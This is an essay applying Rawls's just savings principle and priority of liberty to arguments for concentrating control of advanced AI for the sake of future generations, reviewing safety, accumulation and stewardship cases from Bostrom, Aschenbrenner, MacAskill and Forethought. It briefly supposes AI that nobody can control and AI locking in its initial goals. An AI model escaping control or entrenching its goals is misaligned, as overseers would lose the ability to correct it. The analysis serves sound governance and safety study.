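# The just savings principle and concentrated control of AI for the sake of future generations

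## Rawls's principles of justice and the question of what we owe later generations

Justice between generations is the part of political philosophy about what people owe to those who will live after them. Its usual subjects are savings, public debt, natural resources and the climate. Artificial intelligence has added the question of whether a society may give people alive now less political power so that people not yet born will fare better. Some people think it may, and they support concentrated control of AI, in which a small group (a company's leaders, a government or a single project) decides, without effective checks by others, how to build and use the most capable AI. They expect later generations to be richer, safer or better governed as a result.

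*A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999, revised edition; first published 1971), by the American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002), sets out principles for sharing liberty, power and wealth among people who live at the same time. It also contains the just savings principle, a rule for how much each generation must set aside for the next. Rawls wrote nothing about concentrating control of AI for the sake of future generations, but his theory covers both the concentration of power and the duty to later generations.

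### The argument under test

The case for concentrated control has four steps:

1. A small group takes control of the most capable AI, and nobody outside the group can effectively check it.
2. Because of that control, later generations fare better than they otherwise would.
3. Their gain outweighs what people alive now lose in political equality.
4. Therefore the concentration of control is just.

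Step 2 is a forecast and may be wrong. Even if steps 2 and 3 are both right, step 4 needs a further premise, that a large enough gain to some people can make up for a loss of political standing to others. Utilitarians, who judge institutions by the total well-being they produce, accept that premise. Rawls built a theory to reject it, and writes that giving some people less so that others can flourish may be useful, but that its usefulness does not make it just.

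The phrase "fare better" can also mean three different promises. The first is that concentrated control will speed up growth, so our descendants will live in greater comfort. The second is that it will help ensure we have descendants, because without it a catastrophe may leave none. The third is that control by a few will secure just institutions by preventing tyranny or collapse, and so pass on a free constitution in working order.

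These three promises need separate answers because each offers something different in exchange for the same loss of liberty. The promise of wealth offers comfort in return, an exchange Rawls rejects most plainly. In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, a lecture that revised parts of the theory, Rawls (1981) says that a society may not deny a group equal political liberties because its members might use them to block policies needed for growth. The promise of just institutions offers liberty in return for liberty, which Rawls sometimes allows, on conditions. The promise of survival fits neither description well. The dead have no liberties, so a defender can say that the restriction protects whatever makes any liberty possible. If an argument doesn't separate the three promises, a forecast about growth can seem to have the moral weight of survival.

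### The original position

People who know their own situation tend to favour rules that suit it. Rawls therefore imagines people choosing principles of justice without that knowledge. In this "original position", the parties are behind a "veil of ignorance". None of them knows their class, wealth, talents, religion or aims in life. They also don't know how rich or developed their society is, or which generation they belong to. They do know general facts about economics, psychology and politics, and each wants as much as possible of the "primary goods", which are useful whatever a person's plans are: rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect.

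The parties take no interest in one another's interests, and the fairness of their agreement comes entirely from what they don't know. Since they all have the same information and reason in the same way, none of them has a basis for bargaining, and Rawls can treat their agreement as the choice of one person picked at random.

The veil of ignorance matters a good deal for a bargain over power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* contrasts it with the social contract of John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, whose parties know who they are. In Locke's version, women, racial minorities and men without enough property could rationally give up equal political rights to gain the benefits of government, and a small class of propertied white men would rule. People who fear AI, or who hope to profit from it, might accept concentrated control in much the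 same way. Their acceptance would not show that the terms were fair, because it could reflect their bargaining position.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls's original position by pointing out that an agreement nobody actually made cannot bind anybody. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the reply is that the original position creates no new obligations but helps us find out what our existing convictions about fairness commit us to. Someone who does not share those convictions can reject its conclusions.

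The other objection is more serious. The economist John Harsanyi used a very similar thought experiment to argue for utilitarianism. He argued that a rational person who might turn out to be anyone would choose whatever gives the highest expected well-being. Rawls disagrees because he thinks a person with interests to protect has no reason to accept a lasting loss merely to raise total well-being. Philosophers and economists still argue about this, and anyone who finds Harsanyi's chooser more rational than Rawls's will also find the step from 3 to 4 easier to accept.

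### The two principles and their ranking

Rawls argues that the parties would choose two principles. He revised the wording several times in the course of the book, and the final statement comes in §46. The first principle gives each person an equal right to "the most extensive total system of equal basic liberties" that can coexist with the same liberty for everyone else. The second concerns social and economic inequalities, and it has two parts. Inequalities must be:

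- (a) arranged "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, consistent with the just savings principle";
- (b) tied to "offices and positions open to all under conditions of fair equality of opportunity".

Part (a) is the difference principle. Part (b) requires that people with similar talent and motivation have similar prospects whatever class they were born into, which is more than an absence of discrimination. In the 1981 lecture, Rawls replaced "the most extensive total system" with "a fully adequate scheme", after the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed that measuring liberty by its extent rarely gives a usable answer. Rawls did not change the ranking of the principles.

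Rawls uses "basic liberties" to mean a specific list of freedoms, not freedom in general. The list includes the right to vote and hold office, freedom of speech and assembly, liberty of conscience, freedom of the person, the right to hold personal property, and protection from arbitrary arrest. It does not include the right to own means of production or unlimited freedom of contract.

Because of that omission, the owners of an AI company cannot defend their control of it as a basic liberty. A law that stops most people from building a dangerous system also takes no basic liberty from them. The people who bear the burden of concentrated control lose political power, namely their say over who decides and their ability to remove whoever decides badly.

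Rawls ranks the two principles in what he calls a lexical order, like that of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match. The second principle applies only among arrangements that already satisfy the first. Within the second principle, fair opportunity comes before the difference principle.

Suppose that under arrangement A everyone has equal political liberty and later generations have an income of 100, while under arrangement B a few people rule and later income is 1,000. Someone who weighs the two goods against each other has to assign political equality a value in units of income. If that value is 500, B wins by 1,000 to 600. A high enough value would make A win, but only until someone forecast enough additional growth under B. In a lexical order, A wins because it does better on liberty, and the incomes are never compared, however large B's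 is. On this view, the question in step 3 of the argument is the wrong one whenever the promised gain is economic.

Rawls admits that the ranking looks extreme, and he calls it an approximation that will fail in some circumstances. He also holds that liberty has priority only under "reasonably favorable conditions", meaning that a society's culture, its skill in running institutions and its level of wealth (which need not be especially high) would allow people to exercise these liberties if the political will existed. He thought it evident that the United States met that standard in 1981. An advocate of concentrated control who wants to set the ranking aside therefore has to argue that advanced AI takes a rich democracy outside those conditions, since large benefits alone are not enough.

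### The fair value of political liberty

Rawls considers an old objection, which he associates with radical democrats and socialists, that citizens can keep a formal right to vote while a few people decide everything that matters. He responds by distinguishing a liberty from its worth. Two citizens may have the same right to publish a newspaper, though only one of them can afford to. Rawls accepts this kind of inequality for most liberties, provided the difference principle is satisfied. He makes an exception only for the political liberties, whose fair value the first principle guarantees. This means that citizens who are similarly gifted and motivated should have roughly equal chances of holding office and influencing decisions, whatever their wealth.

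Rawls guarantees fair value only for the political liberties because the political process resembles a public facility with limited space. People with greater means can combine to crowd everyone else out of lawmaking, and the laws then shape everyone's share of other goods. A neighbour's wealth does not stop me from praying in the same way. Rawls does not claim that politics is the highest form of life, and he expects most citizens of a large modern state to care more about other things. But he adds that a society that fails to maintain fair value is unlikely to establish just institutions or keep them.

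In §43 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls argues that once inequalities of wealth pass a certain limit, political liberty tends to lose its value and representative government survives "in appearance only". To keep a society below that limit, he proposes taxes on inheritance and gifts, which are meant to break up concentrations of power rather than to raise revenue. He declines to say where the limit lies and leaves it to political judgment, including "plain hunch". This is a weakness for anyone who wants to apply the theory to AI companies, because it gives them a reason for concern but no threshold.

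### Three forms that control of AI can take

Control of AI may be economic authority, a public office or political power, and Rawls's principles treat these differently.

Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, is a current example of concentrated economic authority. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reported that when the company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, its prospectus gave seven people 50.1 per cent of the voting power through a single share of a special class. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the filing created five classes of common stock and offered only one for sale. A separate trust elects a majority of the board. Outvoted shareholders keep all their rights as citizens, so unequal authority inside an enterprise falls under Rawls's second principle. The test is whether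 the inequality benefits the least advantaged and whether the positions are open to others on fair terms.

A government might instead put a minister or the director of a national project in charge, which would make control of AI a public office. Fair equality of opportunity governs access to that office. The first principle governs how its holder answers to everyone else, because Rawls wants authority over basic policy to rest with a legislature that citizens elect for limited terms and can hold to account.

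Control of AI becomes political power when those who hold it can decide matters for the whole society, whatever their formal title. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how a few companies that hold the computing power, cloud services, data and models can shape the conditions in which everybody else uses AI, including public institutions and governments. It does not conclude that such companies inevitably violate rights, and it describes the danger as greatest where people cannot understand a decision, change providers or obtain a review. *Digital Domination* (2025) goes further, arguing that companies can already influence elections without proper accountability, and that such power makes people less free even if the companies never use it. Even if that last claim is wrong, power over elections and lawmaking falls under the first principle, which guarantees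 the fair value of political liberties, so benefits to the poor cannot excuse it.

The same group may hold all three forms of control, or begin with one and acquire the rest. In practice, controllers have economic authority, however great, as long as a legislature could still tax them, regulate them or break up their organisation against their will. If it could not, they have political power. Concentrated control of AI, as its advocates propose it, means control without effective checks, so it will usually be political power even if a private company exercises it.

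Scholars disagree about whether Rawls's principles apply to private companies. Rawls applies them to the "basic structure" of society, meaning its constitution and its main economic and social arrangements. According to Westerstrand (2025), in *Towards just democracies in the age of pervasive digital systems*, some scholars limit the basic structure to institutions that can coerce people by law, and would leave companies to outside regulation. Others include any organisation that profoundly affects people's lives, and Westerstrand agrees with them about technology companies. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the principles apply to the AI systems that now help decide who gets bail, credit, welfare or a job, because these systems form part of the basic structure.

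Even if the narrow view is right and a company has no duties of justice of its own, the state still has a duty to maintain the fair value of political liberty. It fails in that duty if it lets a company become too powerful for the law to control.

### Why saving for later people is a special problem

The discussion so far concerns people who live in the same society at the same time and can therefore benefit one another. A surgeon's high pay may be just if it brings better care to the worst off, because those who accept the inequality also benefit from it.

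That arrangement does not work between generations, because economic benefits flow only forward in time. We can leave our descendants machines, knowledge and working courts, but they can do nothing for us in exchange. If each generation is richer than the one before, the earliest is the worst off, and no later generation can help it. Any saving then takes from the poorer to give to the richer. Rawls concludes that applying the difference principle across generations would require either no saving or too little to build institutions in which people can use their liberties.

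The Russian thinker Alexander Herzen saw "chronological unfairness" in the fact that later people profit from their predecessors' labour without bearing the same burden, and Immanuel Kant was troubled that only the last generation would live in the building that earlier generations had worked on. Rawls considers these feelings natural but misplaced. Because nobody can change the direction of time, he applies justice only to how institutions deal with it.

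Those who bear the burdens of concentrated control are in the position of Herzen's early labourers, because nobody alive in 2200 can give a vote back to someone who lost it in 2030. But later people are exposed too, because benefits pass only forward in time and they cannot protest if the living use everything up or ruin the climate. The veil of ignorance does not protect them by itself. The parties do not know which generation is theirs, but they know that they all belong to the same one. Their ancestors have either saved or not, and no agreement can change that, so the parties could favour themselves by refusing to save anything. Rawls therefore adds assumptions about what the parties care about and derives from them a separate rule, the just savings principle, which sets a rate of saving for each stage of a society's development.

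## The case for concentrating control of AI to benefit later generations

Supporters of concentrated control write about arms races, engineered diseases and stolen software, and seldom mention Rawls or savings. Few rest their case on future generations alone, and most want to protect people alive now just as much. Most would accept concentration only for a time or on conditions. Their reasons, together with some from writers who do not call for concentrated control, make up three arguments. The safety argument is that concentrated control would ensure that later generations exist, the accumulation argument is that it would provide them with wealth, and the stewardship argument is that it would give them rulers who take their interests seriously.

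### The safety argument

The safety argument has the most support in print. It runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI could destroy civilisation, either because someone misuses it or because nobody can control it.
2. The danger grows with the number of developers and users, because competitors skimp on safety and some users will want to do harm.
3. A single controller, or very few, could slow down, guard the technology and forbid its most dangerous uses.
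4. No arrangement that spreads control more widely would do this well enough.
5. A catastrophe would cost later generations most or all of what they would otherwise have had.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. As an example, he imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. He considers it lucky that a real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to obtain.

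Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing what is forbidden, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade.

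The number of people who control a dangerous system matters because small risks add up. Bostrom points out that when people can each take an action independently, the chance that at least one of them does so approaches certainty as their number grows. Suppose each holder of a dangerous system has a 1 per cent chance of misusing it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so that year is about 5 per cent with five holders and about 63 per cent with a hundred. Bostrom also finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

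Competition can be dangerous even when nobody means harm. In a race to build superintelligence (AI much smarter than any human), the leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to a more reckless rival. Suppose launching now carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, but the rival would launch at a risk of 20 per cent if it took the lead. The leader does better to launch, even though the risk might have fallen to 2 per cent if both had waited a year. A developer without rivals could wait. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes the same pressure to neglect safety among Western developers.

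Bostrom considers milder remedies, such as restricting materials or slowing risky research, but finds that each covers only some cases. General protection would require policing that could stop almost anyone from preparing mass destruction, and global governance that could restrain states. For the policing, he imagines everybody wearing a device with cameras and microphones, with AI checking the recordings as they come in. Nothing in his hypothesis counts against global governance by a single superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. He also argues against waiting until a danger is obvious, because the warning might come only hours or days before the surveillance had to work.

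All this is a reason to concentrate power, but he doesn't claim that it settles the matter. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also warns that if a world government adopted a bad ideology, political progress might end, because nobody could try an alternative and show that it works better. One safeguard he suggests would require several independent parties to consent before anyone could use the surveillance system, so even his drastic remedy allows for checks that concentrated control of AI lacks.

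Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former AI company employee, applies similar reasoning to the companies in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicts that the US government will take charge of developing superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, probably through contracts and a more or less voluntary merger of the leading companies rather than outright nationalisation.

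He favors such a project first because he thinks no private company could stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Whoever copies the weights has in effect copied the system. He also expects commercial competition to push companies at full speed through the most dangerous period, when somebody may need to delay a training run by three months on ambiguous evidence. Finally, he fears that superintelligence would give a chief executive enough military power to overthrow the government. Courts, constitutions and soldiers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, and he trusts them more than any company's board. He therefore sees himself as arguing against a dangerous concentration of private power.

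Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as a forecast, and he isn't confident that a government would manage the task well. He expects private companies to develop the civilian uses once the danger has passed. He writes of serving the free world and all of humanity but makes no separate appeal to people not yet born, so a defender of concentrated control for their sake has to add that argument.

The forecast's political predictions have done poorly so far. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the forecast against events up to 21 May 2026 and found most of its technical predictions on course or supported by evidence. But the companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the democracies had not formed a coalition, although some of the deadlines run to 2027 or later.

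Centralising AI development has some official support. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) reports in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called in 2024 for a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). That goal complicates the safety argument, because merging the American developers would end the race between them, but a national project set up to beat China could speed up the race between the two countries. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise. She warns that a careless project might damage national security more than the present arrangement does, and recommends a board of technical experts with legal authority to block the training of new models.

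### MacAskill's international project

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill tries to keep the benefits of a single project while limiting the power of any one country. He wants a coalition of democracies that includes the United States to have at least a short-term monopoly on building AGI, by which he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The coalition could then pause for a few months at a time, ban especially dangerous uses, bring safer ones forward and protect the model weights more easily.

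| Alternative | What an international project does better | What it does worse |
|---|---|---|
| A project of the US government alone | Limits each country's power and so the risk of dictatorship; has more legitimacy; is likelier to share benefits; may gain a longer lead | Adds bureaucracy, which could cause delay or serious mistakes; makes secrets harder to keep |
| Private companies under regulation | Is likelier to create a monopoly, which reduces racing and leaves time to manage risks; may improve security | Could lead to concentration and abuse of power; may reduce innovation |
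| A global project led by the United Nations | Is more feasible; concedes less to authoritarian states; is less exposed to deadlock in the Security Council | Has less legitimacy; is less likely to include China, which could lead to racing or conflict |

The project's monopoly is its main advantage over regulated companies and also the source of its main danger, which MacAskill's voting rules are meant to limit. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, so it could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as which values to build into the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. He suggests nine founders, so the United States would need the support of at least five of the other eight. The leaders of every founding country could also shut down the project's data centres. *Domestic frontier AI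 regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise proposes that the United States and its allies train the most advanced models together, in partnership with private companies.

Most other countries would have little say. MacAskill admits that his list of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to stop one nation from deciding everything. He supports the plan only tentatively, and worries about bureaucracy, concentrated power, and how unusual this form of government would be.

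In a footnote to *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the same note, he says he has become more hesitant since he first wrote it. He now gives more weight to the possibility that AI improving its own software will produce only a modest burst of progress. He also thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve alignment, the problem of making AI do what its developers intend. If both happen, the danger is smaller, competition does less harm, and the safety argument is much weaker.

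The argument's fourth premise, that nothing less concentrated would work, is the hardest to defend. One defence is that dispersed power may not be an option. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what happens if the first AGI leads quickly to superintelligence. The project that built it might be able to disarm every other military power, automate nearly the whole economy and stop anyone else from catching up, which would make it a world government in practice. A country that refused on principle to plan for concentrated control might then get it anyway, under whichever chief executive or president reached AGI first.

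This argument is a good reply to people who compare a single project with an ideal democracy. But it depends on how fast and how far AI improves itself, and according to the note, the scenario is only "fairly likely" to begin. Someone who accepts the argument also has more reason to build checks into the project early, since nobody outside could impose them later.

### The accumulation argument

The economists whose work supports the accumulation argument do not recommend concentrated control of AI, so the argument as a whole is a reconstruction. Something like it is old. John Maynard Keynes thought that unequal wealth had made possible the great build-up of capital before the First World War. Applied to AI, the reasoning is:

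1. Rich owners reinvest more of their income than other people do.
2. AI makes reinvestment more productive, because machines can do work that used to need people.
3. If a few people own and direct the most capable AI, society therefore builds up capital faster.
4. Later generations inherit that capital and live better.

Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* supplies the first two premises. The rich save more and earn higher returns, partly because small investors cannot buy into many fast-growing private companies. This mattered less in the past because extra capital is of little use without workers. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands. Once machines can replace labour completely, adding more of them remains useful, and saving alone can keep an economy growing.

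To see how much the rate of saving could then matter, suppose capital earns 10 per cent a year no matter how much there is. Owners who reinvest half their income increase their capital by 5 per cent a year, and owners who reinvest a fifth increase it by 2 per cent. After fifty years the first group has about eleven times its original capital, and the second has less than three times. The first group can by then spend more than two and a half times as much as the second, even though it spends a smaller share of its income.

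That calculation concerns the owners, but *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) presents a model in which workers gain too. AI takes over some of their tasks, which moves income to owners, and owners save a larger share as they become wealthier. The long-run interest rate equals ρ/(1 + θW), where W is the owners' wealth, ρ is their impatience and θ is the strength of their wish to hold wealth. As W rises, the rate falls and a larger stock of capital becomes worth keeping. Workers then have more equipment, so their wages rise even though their share of output falls. For example, if output rose from 100 to 240 while the workers' share fell from two-thirds to one-third, their wages would rise from 67 to 80.

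In the same model, an economy that starts with little capital reaches this outcome only if investors overestimate their returns for a time and build too eagerly. If they lose confidence before they have built enough, the economy falls back. The owners finance the boom and consume less while it lasts, so the ordinary sacrifice that saving requires falls on the rich, which makes the argument attractive. But the model leaves out the political power that concentrated control would take from everyone else.

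Caballero treats all owners as one representative capitalist, so the result depends on how much owners save and not on how few they are. A public investment fund with millions of beneficiaries could reinvest at the same rate. To argue from ownership to concentrated control, a defender needs something like the prediction in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025). The paper predicts that AI will favour larger pools of capital, and suggests that investors may eventually earn the most by handing decisions to a few people or AI agents. Its title shows that this is meant as a warning.

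Trammell and Patel expect that, without strong redistribution, almost all wealth will end up with the people who are richest when full automation arrives, or with their heirs, and especially with those who save most. The Gini scale measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. The highest figure on record for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality might settle at around 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone from then on saved at the same rate, earned the same returns and paid the same rate of tax. Wages could not correct this inequality, because nearly all income would go to the owners of machines.

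They propose a global and highly progressive tax on capital. This complicates the accumulation argument, because most people in later generations would share in the abundance only if someone could make the owners pay the tax, and owners who faced no effective checks could refuse.

### The stewardship argument

The stewardship argument must also be reconstructed, because different writers hold different parts of it. It starts from the fact that future people cannot vote, buy anything or protest, so elected politicians and companies have little reason to look after them. A small group that faced no elections and had a binding duty to the long term could give future people's interests proper weight. If that group also knew enough to serve those interests, and kept to its duty, future people would be better off under its control.

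Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, discuss most of these ideas without endorsing the conclusion. Their subject is longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority of the present. They agree that elections focus politicians on the next vote and that voters hold politicians to account for the interests of present citizens. They also explain that early decisions matter so much because institutions tend to last and a very powerful AI might keep its initial goals. Values or rulers could then become so entrenched that later generations could not change them, which longtermists call lock-in. A defender of stewardship can argue that if somebody is going to make such decisions, it should be people who think centuries ahead.

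The argument for leaving such decisions to experts can draw on Condorcet's jury theorem. Under certain conditions, a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter. If 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be right about 2 per cent of the time. So if questions about the distant future are hard enough that ordinary voters do worse than a coin toss, a majority vote is even less likely to be right than a single voter, and a few experts would do better.

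But the questions may be so hard that experts are barely better at answering them than anyone else. Schmidt and Barrett suggest that a society then does better to draw on many points of view. We can't tell from the theorem alone which possibility holds, because it takes the voters' competence as given.

*AGI and World Government* comes closest to using future people as a reason to give fewer living people a say. It argues that a coalition of democracies should govern the first AGI project, and that including every country would add little to the long-term future because most beings who matter morally are future beings, whom neither arrangement would represent. It also measures the gain in moral diversity by the number of people represented. Going from one ruler to a hundred million citizens increases that number a hundred-million-fold, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion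 people increases it only about tenfold.

The note presents these views as weakly held and says they would have to be weighed against many other considerations. Still, the counting shows that the stewardship argument assumes representation is valuable for the variety of opinion it brings to a decision. But a person who is left out loses a say even if the people who remain share all of their opinions.

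The note gives a more practical reason for leaving countries out. In a survey covering 24 countries, 64 per cent of respondents approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project. A wider electorate might therefore make authoritarian rule more likely, and later generations would have to live with the result.

Supporters of the stewardship argument and supporters of the safety argument disagree about who should be in charge. A company with a long-term mission is the obvious candidate for steward, and a trust like the one that elects a majority of Anthropic's board is meant to hold a company to its purpose. Aschenbrenner has no confidence in such arrangements because, he says, special governance structures at AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. Forethought fears that a chief executive with AGI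 could outwit the board or ignore it. Both want a government in charge. But an elected government faces the short-term pressures that stewardship is supposed to avoid, and voters could not remove a government that was insulated from those pressures.

The record of unelected governments doesn't support the case either. Authoritarian governments have done badly on the environment, though some writers have proposed authoritarian rule as an answer to climate change. Schmidt and Barrett know of only one systematic attempt to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals, and it found a strong positive correlation with democracy. One correlation is thin evidence, and it doesn't show that democracy causes the better results. Schmidt and Barrett, who argue for giving the long-term future significant weight, conclude that longtermism is more likely to strengthen the practical case for democracy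 than to weaken it.

Temporary stewardship avoids some of these objections. *AGI and World Government* recommends that any arrangement for governing the first AGI project be temporary, because people will design a better one after more thought and with AI's help. MacAskill's draft treaty would require a permanent settlement within five years of AGI's development, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. Temporary stewards would have to keep the world safe for a few years, avoid irreversible decisions, and give up their power on time, but they would not need special knowledge of what people in later centuries will want.

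## What the just savings principle requires and where it stops

All three arguments for concentrated control assume that people alive now owe a great deal to people not yet born. In §44 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls asks how much they owe because he needs the answer to decide how high a just society should set its social minimum, the level of income it guarantees to everyone. Under the difference principle, a government should keep raising payments to its poorest citizens for as long as their prospects improve. But higher payments need higher taxes, and eventually either the taxes damage the economy so badly that the poor become worse off, or the society can no longer set aside what it owes its successors. The minimum should rise to whichever point comes first, so setting it requires knowing how much the society has to save.

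Rawls does not think anyone can give an exact figure for how much each generation should save. He admits that justice between generations severely tests any ethical theory, and he mostly aims to rule out the extremes.

### Why the difference principle cannot set the rate

Suppose there are only two generations, and each would have an income of 100 if nobody saved. Whatever the first generation saves doubles in value by the time the second receives it.

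| First generation saves | First generation has | Second generation has | Total | Worse-off generation has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 10 | 90 | 120 | 210 | 90 |
| 40 | 60 | 180 | 240 | 60 |

Maximin is the rule of choosing the arrangement under which the worst-off do best. Applied to these two generations, it forbids saving altogether, because any saving pushes the first generation below 100. Even if savings grew a hundredfold, so that 10 units gave the second generation 1,100, the first would still have only 90. HET Website's *Intertemporal Justice*, a survey of economists' work on the problem, gives the same result for a long line of generations in an economy without population growth or technical progress. It also notes an exception that Phelps and Riley found in 1978. When generations overlap, people can get back in old age part of what they saved when young,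 so maximin need not rule out saving.

The result also depends on the second generation being no poorer than the first without help. If the second generation would otherwise have only 60, maximin would require the first to save about 13, leaving both with about 87. So the difference principle can justify helping a generation that faces a foreseeable disaster, but not asking a poor society to build up capital for a richer one, which is why Rawls needs a separate rule for saving.

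### How the parties choose a schedule

The parties in the original position do not know how developed their society is, so they cannot pick the savings rate that would suit them best. They choose a rate, or a range of rates, for every level of development, on the understanding that all generations will keep to the same schedule. Saving a tenth of its income may leave a poor family short of food, while a rich family might hardly notice. The rates therefore start low and rise as a society grows richer.

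The parties may agree only to terms they could honour in good faith whichever generation they turn out to belong to, a condition Rawls calls the strains of commitment. This counts against very high saving rates for early generations, even though later generations would benefit from them. A party that voted for a 60 per cent rate in poor societies, hoping to belong to a rich one, might find itself in a poor one, living on 40 per cent of a very small income. The parties also have a reason not to choose a rate of zero, since everyone except the earliest savers gains if their predecessors saved their share.

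These limits leave a wide range, which Rawls narrows by having the parties think of themselves as both parents and children. They ask how much they would set aside for their children and grandchildren at a given stage, and how much they would feel entitled to claim from their own parents and grandparents. If they would give 5 per cent but expect 15, they have not yet found a fair rate and must adjust one figure or the other until the two agree, allowing for any improvement in circumstances.

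Rawls sets the savings rate from the standpoint of the least advantaged people in each generation. Poor people seldom invest much. They save, in Rawls's sense, by accepting policies that give up immediate gains, such as a higher social minimum, so that the least advantaged of later generations can live better. A rate is fair only if the people who make that sacrifice could accept it.

### Where saving stops

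The parties agree on the two principles of justice before they consider saving, so they know what kind of society they are saving for. It must have enough wealth to support institutions in which everyone can exercise the basic liberties. Once those institutions are secure, justice requires no further net saving.

Net saving is what a society adds to its capital after replacing whatever has worn out. A society no longer required to make net savings must still repair its bridges, train its judges and educate its children. Its members may save more if they wish, but Rawls treats that as a choice they make for other reasons. He sees the savings principle as an application of the natural duty to uphold just institutions and help bring them about, and that duty has a goal people can reach.

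Rawls adds that the last stage of saving "is not one of great abundance", and average income might be fairly low. He thinks that people want meaningful work in free association with others, and that beyond some point great wealth is more likely to get in the way. Many people would dispute this view of the good life, but the stopping point does not depend on it. Even if more wealth always made people happier, justice would not require early generations to provide it to later ones, because they were saving to make justice possible.

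Rawls holds that each generation has its own aims and that none has a stronger claim than any other. He does not regard earlier generations as labourers for the last one.

Rawls defines broadly the capital that people must pass on. It includes factories and machines, but also the knowledge, culture, techniques and skills that make just institutions and the fair value of liberty possible. What one generation owes the next could therefore include research on making AI safe, as well as the skills people acquire by governing themselves, such as organising an opposition party, questioning a minister or running an honest election. A generation that handed every important decision to a small group might leave its successors with far more computing power but far fewer people who knew how to hold a government to account. Rawls does not say how to weigh machines against political skill. But if the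 purpose of saving is to sustain just institutions, no number of machines can fully make up for losing the ability to run them.

The stopping point is a serious difficulty for the accumulation argument. The argument offers later people comfort, which a country has no duty to provide once it has secured just institutions. A defender can reply that no country has secured them yet, so the accumulation stage isn't over. That may well be true, since Rawls's test concerns institutions, and even a rich country can fail it. But a rich country may fail it because money already buys too much political influence, and giving a few people control of the country's most valuable technology would be unlikely to fix that.

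### The utilitarian rate of saving

Rawls was arguing against a line of economics that began with Frank Ramsey's 1928 paper, *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*. Ramsey asked how much a society should save to achieve the greatest total well-being over all time. He rejected pure time preference, which is counting a benefit for less only because it comes later.

The economist Kenneth Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, works through a simple case. Each unit of capital produces α units of output a year, however much capital there is, and people either consume the output or add it to the capital. The utility of consuming an amount c is

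U(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η), with η greater than 1.

The number η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people become richer. If η is 1.5, an extra loaf of bread does about 35 per cent as much good for someone who consumes twice as much. The best rate of saving follows in three steps:

1. Saving one more unit earns a return of α. If consumption grows at a rate g, extra consumption loses value at the rate ηg. The society should save more while α is greater than ηg and less when it is smaller, so the best plan has α = ηg.
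2. If the society saves a constant share s of its output, its capital grows at the rate sα, and so does its consumption. Therefore g = sα.
3. Putting the two equations together gives α = ηsα, so s = 1/η.

The society should save two-thirds of everything it produces if η is 1.5, and half if η is 2. Arrow reports that published estimates put η at 1.5 or less, which means a savings rate of at least two-thirds, and he calls this an "incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". Ramsey conceded that his rule required far more saving than anybody would normally suggest.

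The rate does not depend on how rich the society is and, since α drops out of the result, it does not depend on how productive capital is either. The table compares this rate with a schedule of the kind Rawls describes. Rawls gives no percentages, so the Rawlsian ones are invented for illustration.

| Stage of development | Income per person | Rawlsian net saving (invented) | Left to consume | Utilitarian saving (η = 1.5) | Left to consume |
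|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, with weak institutions | 100 | 3% | 97 | 67% | 33 |
| Growing | 200 | 8% | 184 | 67% | 67 |
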